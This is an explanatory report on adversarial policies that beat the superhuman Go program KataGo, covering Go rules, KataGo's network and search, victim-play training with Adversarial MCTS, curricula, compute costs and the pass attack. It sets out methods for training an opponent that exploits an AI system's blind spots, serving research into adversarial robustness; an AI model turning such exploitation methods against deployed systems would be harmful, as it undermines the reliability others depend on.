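# Adversarial attacks on the Go program KataGo, and why tree search did not stop them

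## KataGo and the parts of Go that the attacks depend on

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, published it in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals have since used it to play against and to analyse games. In 2022 a team of researchers, most of them at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organisation FAR AI, trained a small program solely to beat KataGo. The small program loses to human beginners, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it won more than 97% of its games against a KataGo strong enough to beat professionals.

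Researchers call the program under attack, here KataGo, the victim and the small program trained to beat it the adversary. The adversary steers KataGo into positions that KataGo's neural network misjudges, usually by rating a large ring of stones as safe when it is not. It can do this without playing Go well. Understanding the mistake requires a few of Go's rules and some idea of how KataGo uses its network's estimates to choose a move.

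### Groups, liberties and the score

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty points of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black first. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and each empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group with a single liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

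A chain of stones that loses its last liberty is captured whole, whatever its size. The score counts stones and the space they control, so a player who loses a fifty-stone chain loses fifty points, and the opponent typically gains about fifty. Capturing a large chain late in the game can therefore overturn almost any lead.

Large groups avoid capture by having eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group completely surrounds. An opponent can play into a one-point eye only if the move takes the group's last liberty, because otherwise the new stone has no liberties. To capture a group with one eye, the opponent therefore fills every outside liberty first and the eye last. This never works against a group with two separate eyes, because filling one would still leave the group a liberty in the other, so the group is alive. The project's rulebook, KataGo (2021), *KataGo's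 Supported Go Rules*, defines a strict version of this idea for computers, in which a group is pass-alive if the opponent cannot capture it even when its owner passes every turn.

Many groups without two eyes survive by winning a race to capture an opposing group first. Suppose a black group with four liberties and a white group with three have each other trapped, and White moves first. White cuts Black to three, Black cuts White to two, and they continue until Black takes White's last liberty with one of its own left. A player who moves elsewhere during the race gives the opponent a free move. These races matter for cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up to the 2022 attack, that a human facing the ring attack would capture the stones inside the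 ring before the opponent captures the ring. Those inner stones have few liberties and cannot be defended, so amateurs manage this nearly every time.

In a ko, one player captures a single stone in such a way that the opponent could immediately recapture and restore the previous position. The rules forbid that immediate recapture because the captures could otherwise repeat forever. The opponent must first play elsewhere, preferably with a threat that demands an answer, and may then recapture because the rest of the board has changed. A superko rule extends the ban to every earlier position in the game. Positional superko forbids recreating any earlier arrangement of stones, while situational superko forbids this only when the same player would be next to move.

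A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Computer programs then usually score the board by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which *The game of Go* (Tromp, 2014) presents in ten numbered lines. A player gets one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty point from which paths through empty points lead only to her stones. White moves second and so receives a fixed bonus called komi, which often includes half a point to rule out ties.

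Under this scoring, stones count until someone captures them, even if they are hopeless. Suppose Black has walled off a corner with 20 empty points, worth 20 points. If one doomed white stone is in that corner when the game ends, the remaining 19 empty points count for nobody because the area they form touches both colours, and White scores one point for the stone. Human players rarely capture such stones, because at the end they agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Tromp's page also allows this, but only when both sides consent, and a program that scores the board automatically has no way to get that consent.

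Wang and colleagues played their test games by a slightly softened version of these rules, with a komi of 6.5. Before counting, the computer removes stones inside areas that the opponent holds with pass-alive groups and leaves all other stones on the board. The researchers chose these rules to suit KataGo, which trained under many rule sets and receives the current rules as part of its input. No rule set was more common in its training than this one. Wu estimated its share at between a few per cent and 20%, depending on which minor variations one counts.

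### The network and its training

KataGo is built around a convolutional neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers whose layers each combine information from neighbouring points of the board. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists the network's inputs: the stones, the last five moves, the points where a ko forbids play, a few tactical hints, and marks for stones whose group has one, two or three liberties. No input distinguishes a group with four liberties from a group with twelve, so the layers have to compute the larger counts. Because a single convolution reaches only nearby points, Wu also added layers that average certain features over the whole board and feed the result back to every point.

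The two most important outputs of KataGo's network come from the policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, including a pass, and the value head, which gives the chance of winning from the current position. The network also predicts the final score, the eventual owner of each point, and the opponent's reply. The score prediction has some influence on the moves, because in Wu's design the search adds a modest bonus to its estimate of winning for a larger expected margin. Wang and colleagues describe these extra outputs as serving only to speed up training, which is therefore not quite right for the score.

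KataGo learned by self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. In each round the current network plays games against itself, with a search before every move. The search usually finds somewhat better moves than the policy head alone, and training then pulls the policy head towards the search's choices and the value head towards the results of the games. The stronger network plays the next round. The core of the quantity that training minimises, leaving out the terms for the extra outputs, is

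$$L = 1.5\,\log\frac{1}{p} \;+\; \sum_{m} s(m)\,\log\frac{1}{q(m)} \;+\; 0.00003\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the value head gave to the game's actual result, so the first term is large when the value head was confidently wrong. In the second term, $s(m)$ is the share of the search's effort that went to the move $m$, and $q(m)$ is the probability that the policy head gave it. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The value head learns slowly because every position in a game is trained on the same noisy label, the game's winner. To get more finished games from the same amount of computation, Wu used a full search for only a quarter of the moves and a much shorter one for the rest.

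Wu deliberately trained KataGo on odd positions because he wanted it to handle games in which both sides had played badly, so that amateurs could also use it for analysis. Training games varied in board size, komi and handicap, 5% of them began with intentionally unusual openings, and the program occasionally branched off to try a move that a full search might never choose. But this variety came from random draws and the network's own policy, and no opponent was looking for its weak points. In the 2019 run, a new network was promoted only if it won at least 100 of 200 games against the current one, which could reveal a drop in ordinary strength but not a blind spot that both networks shared.

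KataGo's main 2019 training run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips, produced 4.2 million games, and ended slightly ahead of ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had beaten top professionals. Volunteers then contributed computing power to a much longer run. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, compared with 20 in the 2019 network. They call it Latest, and this report calls it the 2022 network. They estimated that training it took at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100). Tseng and colleagues later estimated 21,681.

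### From estimates to a move

The network can play alone by taking a move straight from the policy head, but KataGo normally adds Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores future positions one at a time. Each step, called a visit, starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until the search chooses a move that is not there yet. The search adds the resulting position to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes the new estimate in the average for every position on the path. One visit per move means no search, because the network evaluates only the current position.

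At each position the walk takes the move $c$ with the highest value of a formula called PUCT:

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average estimate over all positions examined so far beneath the move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy head gives the move. $N(c)$ is the number of visits through the move so far, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits through all the available moves. The constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$, which Wu set at 1.1, controls the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves with high average estimates. The second is a bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

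A move that has received no visits has no average, so the formula needs a stand-in. KataGo takes the average of the parent position and subtracts a penalty:

$$V(c) = V(n) - 0.2\,\sqrt{P_{\mathrm{explored}}}$$

Here $n$ is the parent position and $P_{\mathrm{explored}}$ is the total policy probability of the moves that already have visits. Once the search has visited the moves to which the policy head gives high probability, it treats any other move as somewhat worse. This is usually correct, and it saves a lot of computation because most legal moves in Go are bad.

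The policy head strongly affects how soon the search tries a move. Suppose a position has two possible moves, and outcomes are rated from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win. The policy head gives the first move 99% and the second 1%, and every position after the first move is evaluated at 0.6. The search gives the second move a default value of about 0.4 and doesn't try it until after roughly 500 visits. If the policy head had given it 10%, the search would have tried it after about 15. Wu also notes that when all moves have equal values, visits end up roughly proportional to the policy probabilities, so the search largely reproduces the distribution it started from.

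MCTS values a move by averaging the ratings of the positions searched under it. If a hundred positions lie under a move, 99 of them rated 0.6 and one a certain loss rated −1, the average is 0.584. A classical exhaustive search would reject the move as soon as it had established that the opponent could force that loss. In MCTS the average falls only as more visits go to the losing line, which happens because the search picks the opponent's best move on the opponent's turns. With unlimited visits, the search eventually tries every legal reply and the averages move towards the truth, but this can take an impractical number of visits when the network's estimates are badly wrong.

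When its search ends, KataGo chooses a move mainly by visit count. The chance of playing a move is proportional to $N(c)^{1/\tau}$, where $N(c)$ is the move's visit count and the temperature $\tau$ controls the randomness. At $\tau = 0.2$, a move with twice the visits of another is 32 times as likely to be played, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 1. Visit counts are more reliable than average values because a move with three visits may have a high average by luck, whereas one with three thousand has kept its average high over many more evaluations. In matches against other programs, Wu used a refinement that compares cautious lower estimates of each move's value.

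### How strong the 2022 network is

Estimates of KataGo's strength use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss. KataGo has never played enough professionals to earn a rating on goratings.org, which rates professional players, so Wang and colleagues used a chain of comparisons to place the 2022 network on that site's scale. The top human there was rated 3845 when they wrote.

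The rating estimate for the 2022 KataGo network without search starts with ELF OpenGo, which at 80,000 visits per move had won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30. The estimate assumes that this program would win at least 90% of games against the best human, which puts it 400 points higher, at 4245. Its final version was about 150 points stronger, at 4395. The best KataGo network of 2019 was slightly ahead of that version, so it was given the same rating. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against that 2019 network at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds another 834 points to the 2019 network's strength. Subtracting both from 4395 leaves 2738, the level of a weak professional. The ratings with search come from games between KataGo networks at different visit counts.

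| Visits per move | Estimated rating of the 2022 network | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 3063 | within the world's top 500 |
| 512 | about 4500 | over 600 points above the top player |
| 4,096 | about 5120 | far beyond any human |

The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, who estimate that play becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. The last row is based on a later comparison by Tseng and colleagues, who kept 2738 as their starting point, so any error in that number also affects their result.

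The figure of 2738 is uncertain. A record of 20 wins and no losses against four professionals shows only that the win rate against them was at least 83%, at 95% confidence. The step from 1,600 to 80,000 visits is an extrapolation along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Wang and colleagues checked the estimate against the online server KGS, where a slightly older network playing without search ranked alongside the top 100 European players, though people there play less seriously than in tournaments and some of them cheat. An error of two or three hundred points would noticeably move the threshold of 128 visits, but the network would still be superhuman at 512 visits.

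Every link in the chain also depends on strength being transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C by a margin that the ratings predict. This seems a reasonable approximation among programs that learned in similar ways, but it fails completely for the adversary. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. As an Elo result, that would rate the adversary above 5,700 and make it by far the best Go player ever, although beginners beat it.

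### Exploitability, and why self-play looked safe

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. Wang and colleagues made this non-transitivity one of their criteria for an attack. Anyone with enough computing power can beat KataGo by training a better Go player, but that would not reveal a specific weakness. A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs must be winning by some means other than good play.

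Game theory has a measure for the weakness itself. The exploitability of a fixed player $\pi$ is the gain that a best-possible opponent could make against it, compared with perfect play on both sides:

$$\mathrm{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi',\pi) - v$$

Here $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the average result for an opponent $\pi'$, and $v$ is the result when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the players share the colours evenly, $v$ is zero. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, but any particular opponent gives a lower bound. An adversary that wins 97.3% of such games shows that exploitability is at least about 0.95, where the greatest possible value is 1. Ordinary ratings don't measure exploitability, because they average over the opponents a player happened to face.

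KataGo was certain to be exploitable to some degree, since no program plays Go perfectly. But there were good reasons to expect its weaknesses to be hard to find. It trained by playing against itself, so its opponent was always exactly as strong as it was and playing to win. Any simple trick should have turned up in those games, and the network should then have learned to counter it.

Theory also made it plausible that self-play would produce a robust player, but did not guarantee it for KataGo. Naive self-play can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who knows only rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each side plays its best response to the average of the other's past play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, those averages provably approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies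 that neither side can improve on alone. A player at equilibrium has an exploitability of zero. KataGo's training resembles this procedure only loosely. Its opponent is the current network, its training data come from a moving window of recent games, and its improvement step is a search of perhaps a thousand visits, which falls well short of a best response.

Another argument came from Czarnecki and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, with many rock-paper-scissors loops among mediocre players and few among excellent ones. If so, self-play might go in circles early on, but a program as strong as KataGo should be past these loops. The loop that Wang and colleagues found does not fit this picture well, because it links a player near the very top of the skill range to one near the bottom. Self-play trains a program against ever stronger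 opponents, so it would not meet such a weak one. Wang and colleagues had picked KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

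## How an adversary is trained against a frozen KataGo

Through self-play, KataGo regularly faced strong opponents, but none trained solely to beat it. Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent, using ground rules from earlier work on simulated robots.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether a player could make an opponent's neural network fail just by the way the player acted in a shared environment. Researchers already knew that small changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it, but an attacker outside the laboratory rarely controls the pixels. For example, a pedestrian who wants to confuse a self-driving car can change the camera's image only by moving in front of it.

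In one of the games Gleave and colleagues tested, a humanoid robot tries to run across a finish line while another tries to block it. Other researchers had trained the runner by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave's team froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and a sound runner would easily have beaten it.

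To check that the adversary wasn't winning just by getting in the way, the researchers held the runner's reading of its opponent's position constant. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, but lost 78% against the ordinary blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the normal runner. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner, so training must have found particular postures that were. These robots were well below human level, so it was unclear whether a much stronger player would fail in the same way.

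### What the attacker may do

In the attack on KataGo, the adversary places a stone or passes on its turn, like an ordinary player. The people who train it have gray-box access to the victim, meaning they can run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights. Gleave and colleagues allowed themselves less access, since they could only observe the victim's actions. KataGo is open source, so the researchers could have used its weights. Because they chose not to, their method also fits commercial programs that a customer can run but not inspect. The restriction also excludes a trivial result, because Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker with the weights could copy the victim and win half the games without any training.

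The victim's weights stay fixed while the adversary trains. Developers often release networks with frozen weights, and in safety-critical systems they normally freeze a model after testing it so that later training cannot introduce new faults. A frozen victim also cannot learn from its losses, so a trick that works once is likely to keep working.

This attack uses only legal moves, unlike one that Lan, Zhang and colleagues developed at about the same time in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). They added one or two stones to positions from recorded games without changing who was winning, according to KataGo's evaluation with 800 visits per move. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay inside either side's territory and changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. Because KataGo might misjudge the altered position,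 the researchers made it also consider the best move from the original position.

The attack succeeded on a game if, at some point, the program under test chose a sound move in the original position but, in the altered one, a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. Lan and colleagues tested 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. They found such a point in every game when KataGo played without search, and in 68% of the games when it used 50 visits per move. Their abstract gives 58%, but in the detailed results that is the rate for misleading KataGo's estimate of who is winning. Three amateur players agreed at a glance that 90% of the added stones were meaningless.

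Wang and colleagues object that the positions Lan and colleagues found by adding stones could not come up in play. KataGo's network receives the last five moves as part of its input, and the added stones enter that record as moves. The record then implies that KataGo has just chosen to play a pointless stone. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues' results suggest that much of the attack's success came from the move record. When they averaged the network's policy over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack against KataGo without search fell from 84% to 58%. They also acknowledge that they could not steer a game towards the positions they had found.

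Lan and colleagues objected that the first adversary Wang and colleagues published, the pass adversary, wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, while dead stones are still on the board, and would lose if the players removed those stones as humans do. This is true of the pass adversary, but not of the later cyclic adversary, which wins by capturing KataGo's stones.

### What counts as success

Wang and colleagues judged their attack by its win rate and by the computing time the adversary needed, both in training and during a game. They also recorded the margin of victory but did not train for it. If win rate were the only measure, an attacker could succeed by training KataGo longer than its developers had, or by letting it search longer on every move.

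An adversary that beats KataGo after training with little compute might just be a strong Go player trained more efficiently, so the researchers also required non-transitivity, meaning that the adversary had to lose to players KataGo can beat. Both of their adversaries met this condition by losing to human amateurs.

### Victim-play

Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. After each of the adversary's moves, the victim answers according to fixed probabilities, so its answers are simply part of how the adversary's surroundings behave. If $T(s,a)$ is the position that follows when a player makes the move $a$ in the position $s$, the adversary next has to move in

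$$s' = T\big(T(s,a),\,b\big), \qquad b \sim \pi_v\big(\cdot \mid T(s,a)\big)$$

where $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy and $b$ is a reply drawn from it. Reinforcement learning, the method of learning from rewards by trial and error, applies directly to problems of this kind. A perfect solution would be the best possible opponent for this victim, and its average result would equal the victim's exploitability.

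Wang and colleagues look for an approximate solution with victim-play, which is almost the same loop that trained KataGo. In each round, the current adversary plays many games against the frozen victim. The adversary runs a search of 600 visits before each move, while the victim picks its moves in its usual way, with or without search. After each game, the program stores only the positions in which the adversary was to move, along with the weight the search gave each move and the final result. Training then updates the adversary's policy and value heads as in self-play, and the new network plays the next round.

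If the program also stored the victim's turns, training would push the adversary towards imitating KataGo, which would at best produce an even match.

The adversary's value head learns to predict how often a position leads to a win against this one victim, whereas a value head trained by self-play learns how often it leads to a win when both players play like KataGo. The adversary's value head can therefore give a high value to a position that the adversary would lose against any competent opponent, provided that KataGo reliably goes wrong in it. Wang and colleagues checked this for the pass adversary in 250 games. On the adversary's second-to-last move, its value head predicted a win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8% of the games.

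The researchers left out handicap games, random changes to komi and the branching of games into unusual moves, which KataGo's training includes to make it a useful teacher in many situations. They also dropped the rule that a new network must beat the old one, because training was stable without it. They kept the variety of board sizes, from 7-by-7 to 19-by-19, with 35% of games on the full-sized board.

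### Searching against a known opponent

Ordinary MCTS uses a player's own network to predict both sides' moves, which suits self-play because both sides are the same network. In victim-play, it would lead the adversary to expect KataGo to reply as the adversary itself would, and with enough visits the search would settle on the replies that are worst for the adversary. This would steer the adversary away from traps, because a trap is a bad move against an opponent who answers it correctly.

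Suppose the adversary can make a move that wins the game unless KataGo finds one particular reply, which wins for KataGo. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a search that assumes the best reply values the move at −1. But if KataGo's policy head gives the right reply a probability of only 5%, the move is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 against KataGo. The adversary has to use the second value, which it can calculate because gray-box access lets it query KataGo's network for those probabilities.

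Wang and colleagues call their modified search Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. At positions where the adversary is to move, the search applies the PUCT formula as KataGo does, with probabilities from the adversary's own policy head. However, it replaces the average estimate $V(c)$ and the visit count $N(c)$ with weighted versions, $V_w(c)$ and $N_w(c)$, which include some positions and leave out others. At positions where the victim is to move, the search draws a reply at random from the victim's policy instead of maximising or minimising anything, so it follows a reply with a 70% probability on about 70% of its passes through that position.

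Each position $x$ in the tree has a weight:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the adversary is to move} \\ 1 & \text{if the game is over} \\ 0 & \text{if the victim is to move and the game continues} \end{cases}$$

$N_w(c)$ is the sum of the weights of all the positions beneath a move, including the one it leads to, and $V_w(c)$ is the weighted average of their value estimates. If a move has ten unfinished positions beneath it, and the victim is to move in four of them, the move counts as having six visits. This rule suits the adversary because its network has never trained on positions where the victim is to move, so its estimates there would be unreliable. At the end of the search, the adversary chooses its move as KataGo does, but uses $N_w(c)$ instead of the ordinary visit count.

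The variants of A-MCTS differ in how accurately they model the victim. A-MCTS-S (S for "sample") takes the victim's replies directly from its policy head. This nearly matches a victim that plays without search. The difference is that KataGo evaluates several rotated and mirrored copies of the board and averages the results before it moves. A-MCTS-S++ reproduces that averaging. A-MCTS-R, the recursive variant, runs a complete new search for the victim whenever the victim is to move.

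| Variant | What it assumes about the victim | Cost of predicting one reply |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | plays from its policy head, without search | one evaluation of the victim's network |
| A-MCTS-S++ | the same, averaged over rotated and mirrored boards | up to eight evaluations |
| A-MCTS-R | searches before every move | as many evaluations as the victim has visits |

Only the recursive variant accurately models a victim that searches, and even then the victim's real move can differ from the predicted one because the search is partly random. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, a 600-visit adversary would need roughly a million evaluations of the victim's network to choose a single move. Wang and colleagues also proposed training a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves that KataGo makes after searching. This would take no more computation per move than A-MCTS-S, but the copy would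 have to start from KataGo's weights, which gray-box access does not provide.

How much accurate prediction of the victim's replies matters depends on the adversary. The pass adversary trained only against victims without search. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits, it won 15% of its games against the 2022 network at 8 visits. With A-MCTS-R, the recursive variant, which predicts KataGo's replies better, it won 88%. When the victim used 16 visits, A-MCTS-R won only 8%. Giving A-MCTS-S more visits did not help, since the deeper search still used the wrong model of the victim.

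Against victims with up to 128 visits, the finished cyclic adversary did so well with A-MCTS-S that the recursive variant brought no improvement. Averaging over mirrored boards didn't help either. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and more may even have hurt. A model of KataGo without search was therefore good enough to plan an attack on a KataGo that searches, which suggests that search does not regularly change the moves on which the attack depends. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary did gain from the recursive variant. Wang and colleagues saw signs that the finished one might also gain against victims with very large searches, but a full test would have taken too much compute.

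Timbers, Bard and colleagues, a group that included several DeepMind researchers, had arrived at the same idea separately. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022; preprint 2020), they set out to measure how badly a fixed player could lose. Their search also queries that player's policy whenever the player is to move, or a trained stand-in if the real policy is slow. A poor stand-in weakens the attack but doesn't invalidate the result, because whatever the attacker wins is still a lower limit on the player's exploitability. The method also covers games with hidden information, such as poker, where the search uses the fixed player's known policy to infer which cards that player is likely to hold. In games small enough for an exact calculation, the trained attacker came close to the best possible one.

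Their Go victim was a private replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go, chess and shogi. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack beat the replica in 90% of games when it played without search and in 65% when it used 800 visits. The replica's strength is unclear because it had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through three chains of comparison with other programs and human players, and the estimates ranged from about the world's top 300 to slightly better than any human. The attack on KataGo left less doubt about the victim's strength, because it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

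### A random start and a ladder of opponents

The adversary begins as a network with random weights. Gray-box access rules out starting from the victim's weights, and Wang and colleagues also wanted the adversary to explore odd ways of playing instead of refining good Go. Its network is much smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels (the number of values each layer computes for every point on the board), while KataGo's 2022 network has 40 blocks and 256 channels. Each block contains two convolutions over 3-by-3 windows, which need about $2 \times 9 \times C^2$ weights for $C$ channels, or roughly 1 million weights in total for the adversary and 47 million for the victim. One evaluation of the victim's network takes about 48 times as much arithmetic, so most of the computation in the adversary's search probably goes to predicting KataGo.

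A random network loses practically every game against a strong program, and if every game is a loss, the results give no information about which moves were better. KataGo's extra outputs help somewhat, because the adversary's network also learns to predict the score and who will own each point, both of which vary from one lost game to the next.

The researchers trained the adversary on a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are saved versions of the network from throughout its training. The pass adversary started against a 20-block checkpoint and moved on to the next one whenever it won more than 50% of its games. After six checkpoints, all playing without search, it reached the 2022 network.

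The cyclic adversary's curriculum was much longer, with 28 stages. By then Wang and colleagues had fixed the premature passing with a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can no longer change the outcome, and every victim in this curriculum used it. The first victim was a very early checkpoint with a network no larger than the adversary's. Ten more checkpoints followed, with networks of 6, 10, 15, 20 and finally 40 blocks. Once the adversary had beaten the 2022 network without search, the victim kept that network and its visits per move increased, first doubling from 2 to 4 to 8 and eventually reaching 131,072. To move up a stage, the adversary had to win 50% of its games until the victim had 2 visits, and 75% from then on.

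The adversary had to replace its methods as its opponents got stronger, because different checkpoints have different weaknesses. An adversary that had learned to beat the first checkpoint of the long curriculum did poorly against the later ones, and the finished adversary did poorly against that first checkpoint. The finished pass adversary won 99.9% of its games against the 2022 network but only about 22% against the 20-block checkpoint it had started training against. The early opponents were useful mainly because the adversary could sometimes beat them, which gave it wins to learn from.

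The starting point affects which weakness training finds. In another run against the 2022 network with the anti-passing rule, Wang and colleagues began from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. The resulting adversary steered games towards a seki, a standoff in which neither side can play without losing stones. KataGo would normally pass there, but the rule forbade it, so KataGo played into the standoff and lost its stones. The exploit failed against KataGo without the rule, so the flaw was in the rule. The adversary trained from random weights wins with or without the rule.

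### What the attacks cost

The pass adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train and the cyclic adversary 2,223. Wang and colleagues used several kinds of GPU and converted the time into V100 days by measuring how fast each kind generated games. They estimated that the cyclic adversary took 14% of the computation used to train the 2022 KataGo network, while Tseng and colleagues estimated 10%. Both groups used the same figure for the adversary, but Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days and Tseng and colleagues 21,681.

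The lower estimate starts from the 6,730 GPU-days that KataGo's developers documented for the part of the training that ran on private hardware. Volunteers' computers did the rest. The 2022 network had trained on about 2.4 times as many rows of data as the last network of the private run, so Wang and colleagues multiplied the documented figure by that ratio. The result is probably too low, because the volunteers' computers ran only the larger networks and searched more deeply per move, so the 14% is best read as an upper estimate. The result could instead be too high if KataGo reused stored network evaluations much more often in the volunteer phase, since each row would then have taken less compute.

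The cyclic adversary played about 1 million games in training, less than 2% of the 57 million used to train the 2022 network. This percentage is much lower than the one for compute because the victim's search uses most of the compute in a victim-play game. On average, a game took about 19 seconds of V100 time for the pass adversary, whose victims never searched, and about 190 seconds for the cyclic adversary.

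Most of the 2,223 GPU-days of training were against victims that search. Tseng and colleagues report that after 164 GPU-days the adversary could already beat the 2022 network playing without search, before it had found the cyclic attack. After 750 GPU-days it won 65% of its games against the network with the anti-passing rule and 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%. The remaining 1,000 or so GPU-days raised this to 95.7%, although by the end of training the adversary was practising against victims with far more than 4,096 visits.

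Search therefore increases the computation needed to attack KataGo, even where it doesn't make KataGo safe. This also limits defenders who want to train KataGo against many different attacks. When Tseng and colleagues alternated between training attackers and training defences, the attackers took 18 times as much computation to train as the defences. In other experiments, they saved some computation by starting the training of new adversaries from existing ones. They also call for attack algorithms that need less computation and suggest, among other things, latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal signals directly instead of finding whole games that make it fail.

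Another way to save computation is to look for situations a program handles badly without training an opponent to bring them about. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this for TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. The method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position. For each cell it stores the starting situation in which TiZero does worst compared with an existing reference program, then makes small changes to the stored situations and keeps any that turn out worse still. This maps TiZero's weaknesses over the whole pitch. In Go, as with Lan and colleagues' altered positions, an attacker would still need a way to lead KataGo into the positions such a search found.

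## The pass attack and the cyclic attack, move by move

The pass adversary walls off one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and then places stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture. In the typical game that FAR AI's *Pass attack* describes, KataGo passes without removing those stones. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the computer counts the board.

### How KataGo passes and loses

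Suppose the adversary plays Black and holds a corner worth 100 points, counting its stones and the space they enclose. The rest of the board has 20 scattered black stones, 50 white stones played by KataGo, and 191 empty points. If every empty area there touches at least one scattered black stone, neither player scores the 191 points. Black scores 120 and White scores 50 plus the komi of 6.5, so Black wins by 63.5. If White had captured the 20 stones before passing, it would have won by 167.5.

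Wang and colleagues report that the pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network without search. They examined another 250 games to see how KataGo lost. KataGo lost all 247 games in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. After KataGo's last move in these games, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%. The network also predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.3.

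Passing is reasonable for a player who really is 134 points ahead, so KataGo's mistake is in its score estimate. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games look too different from self-play for KataGo's estimates to carry over. A neural network can learn to judge such positions, since the adversary's much smaller one does. Its mean squared error just before the end of the game was 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's. These correspond to typical errors of about 2 and 223 points.

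To test whether scattering stones was enough to beat KataGo, the researchers wrote simple programs that involve no learning. One plays at random along the outermost line of the board that still has room, another plays anywhere at random, and a third mirrors the opponent's moves. The edge program did best, winning 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. But these programs usually won only because of komi and almost never won as Black, whereas the pass adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points. An older 20-block checkpoint did worse than the 2022 network, losing every game without search to both the edge program and the random one. None of the simple programs did well once KataGo had four visits per move.

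Even a little search lets KataGo avoid the mistake, because the adversary punishes it with a single move. The search only has to try KataGo's pass and then the adversary's pass in reply. The second pass ends the game, so the search scores the finished board exactly instead of relying on the network's estimate. Without search, KataGo doesn't look ahead to these moves. Even with A-MCTS-R, the adversary's win rate fell from 88% at eight visits to 8% at 16, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked. FAR AI notes that in the games the adversary lost, KataGo played on until the board was nearly full.

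The first version of the paper, in 2022, reported much better results against search, including an 80% win rate at 32 visits with A-MCTS-S. Wu, KataGo's creator, tested the positions where KataGo had passed in the published games. According to a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, he found that the network alone leaned towards passing in those positions, but even a tiny amount of search stopped it. Wu thought a bug in KataGo's own code for running matches was a plausible explanation for the difference. The paper's revised figures are much closer to his findings.

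### Is it only a quirk of the scoring?

Many Go players were unimpressed. When a user posted one of the sample games in the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), the first reply was that KataGo, playing White, had won. Others wrote that the adversary had beaten the rule set or the server and won on a technicality. Every rule set on that server includes a phase in which players remove dead stones, after which the adversary, left with its corner, would lose by a wide margin.

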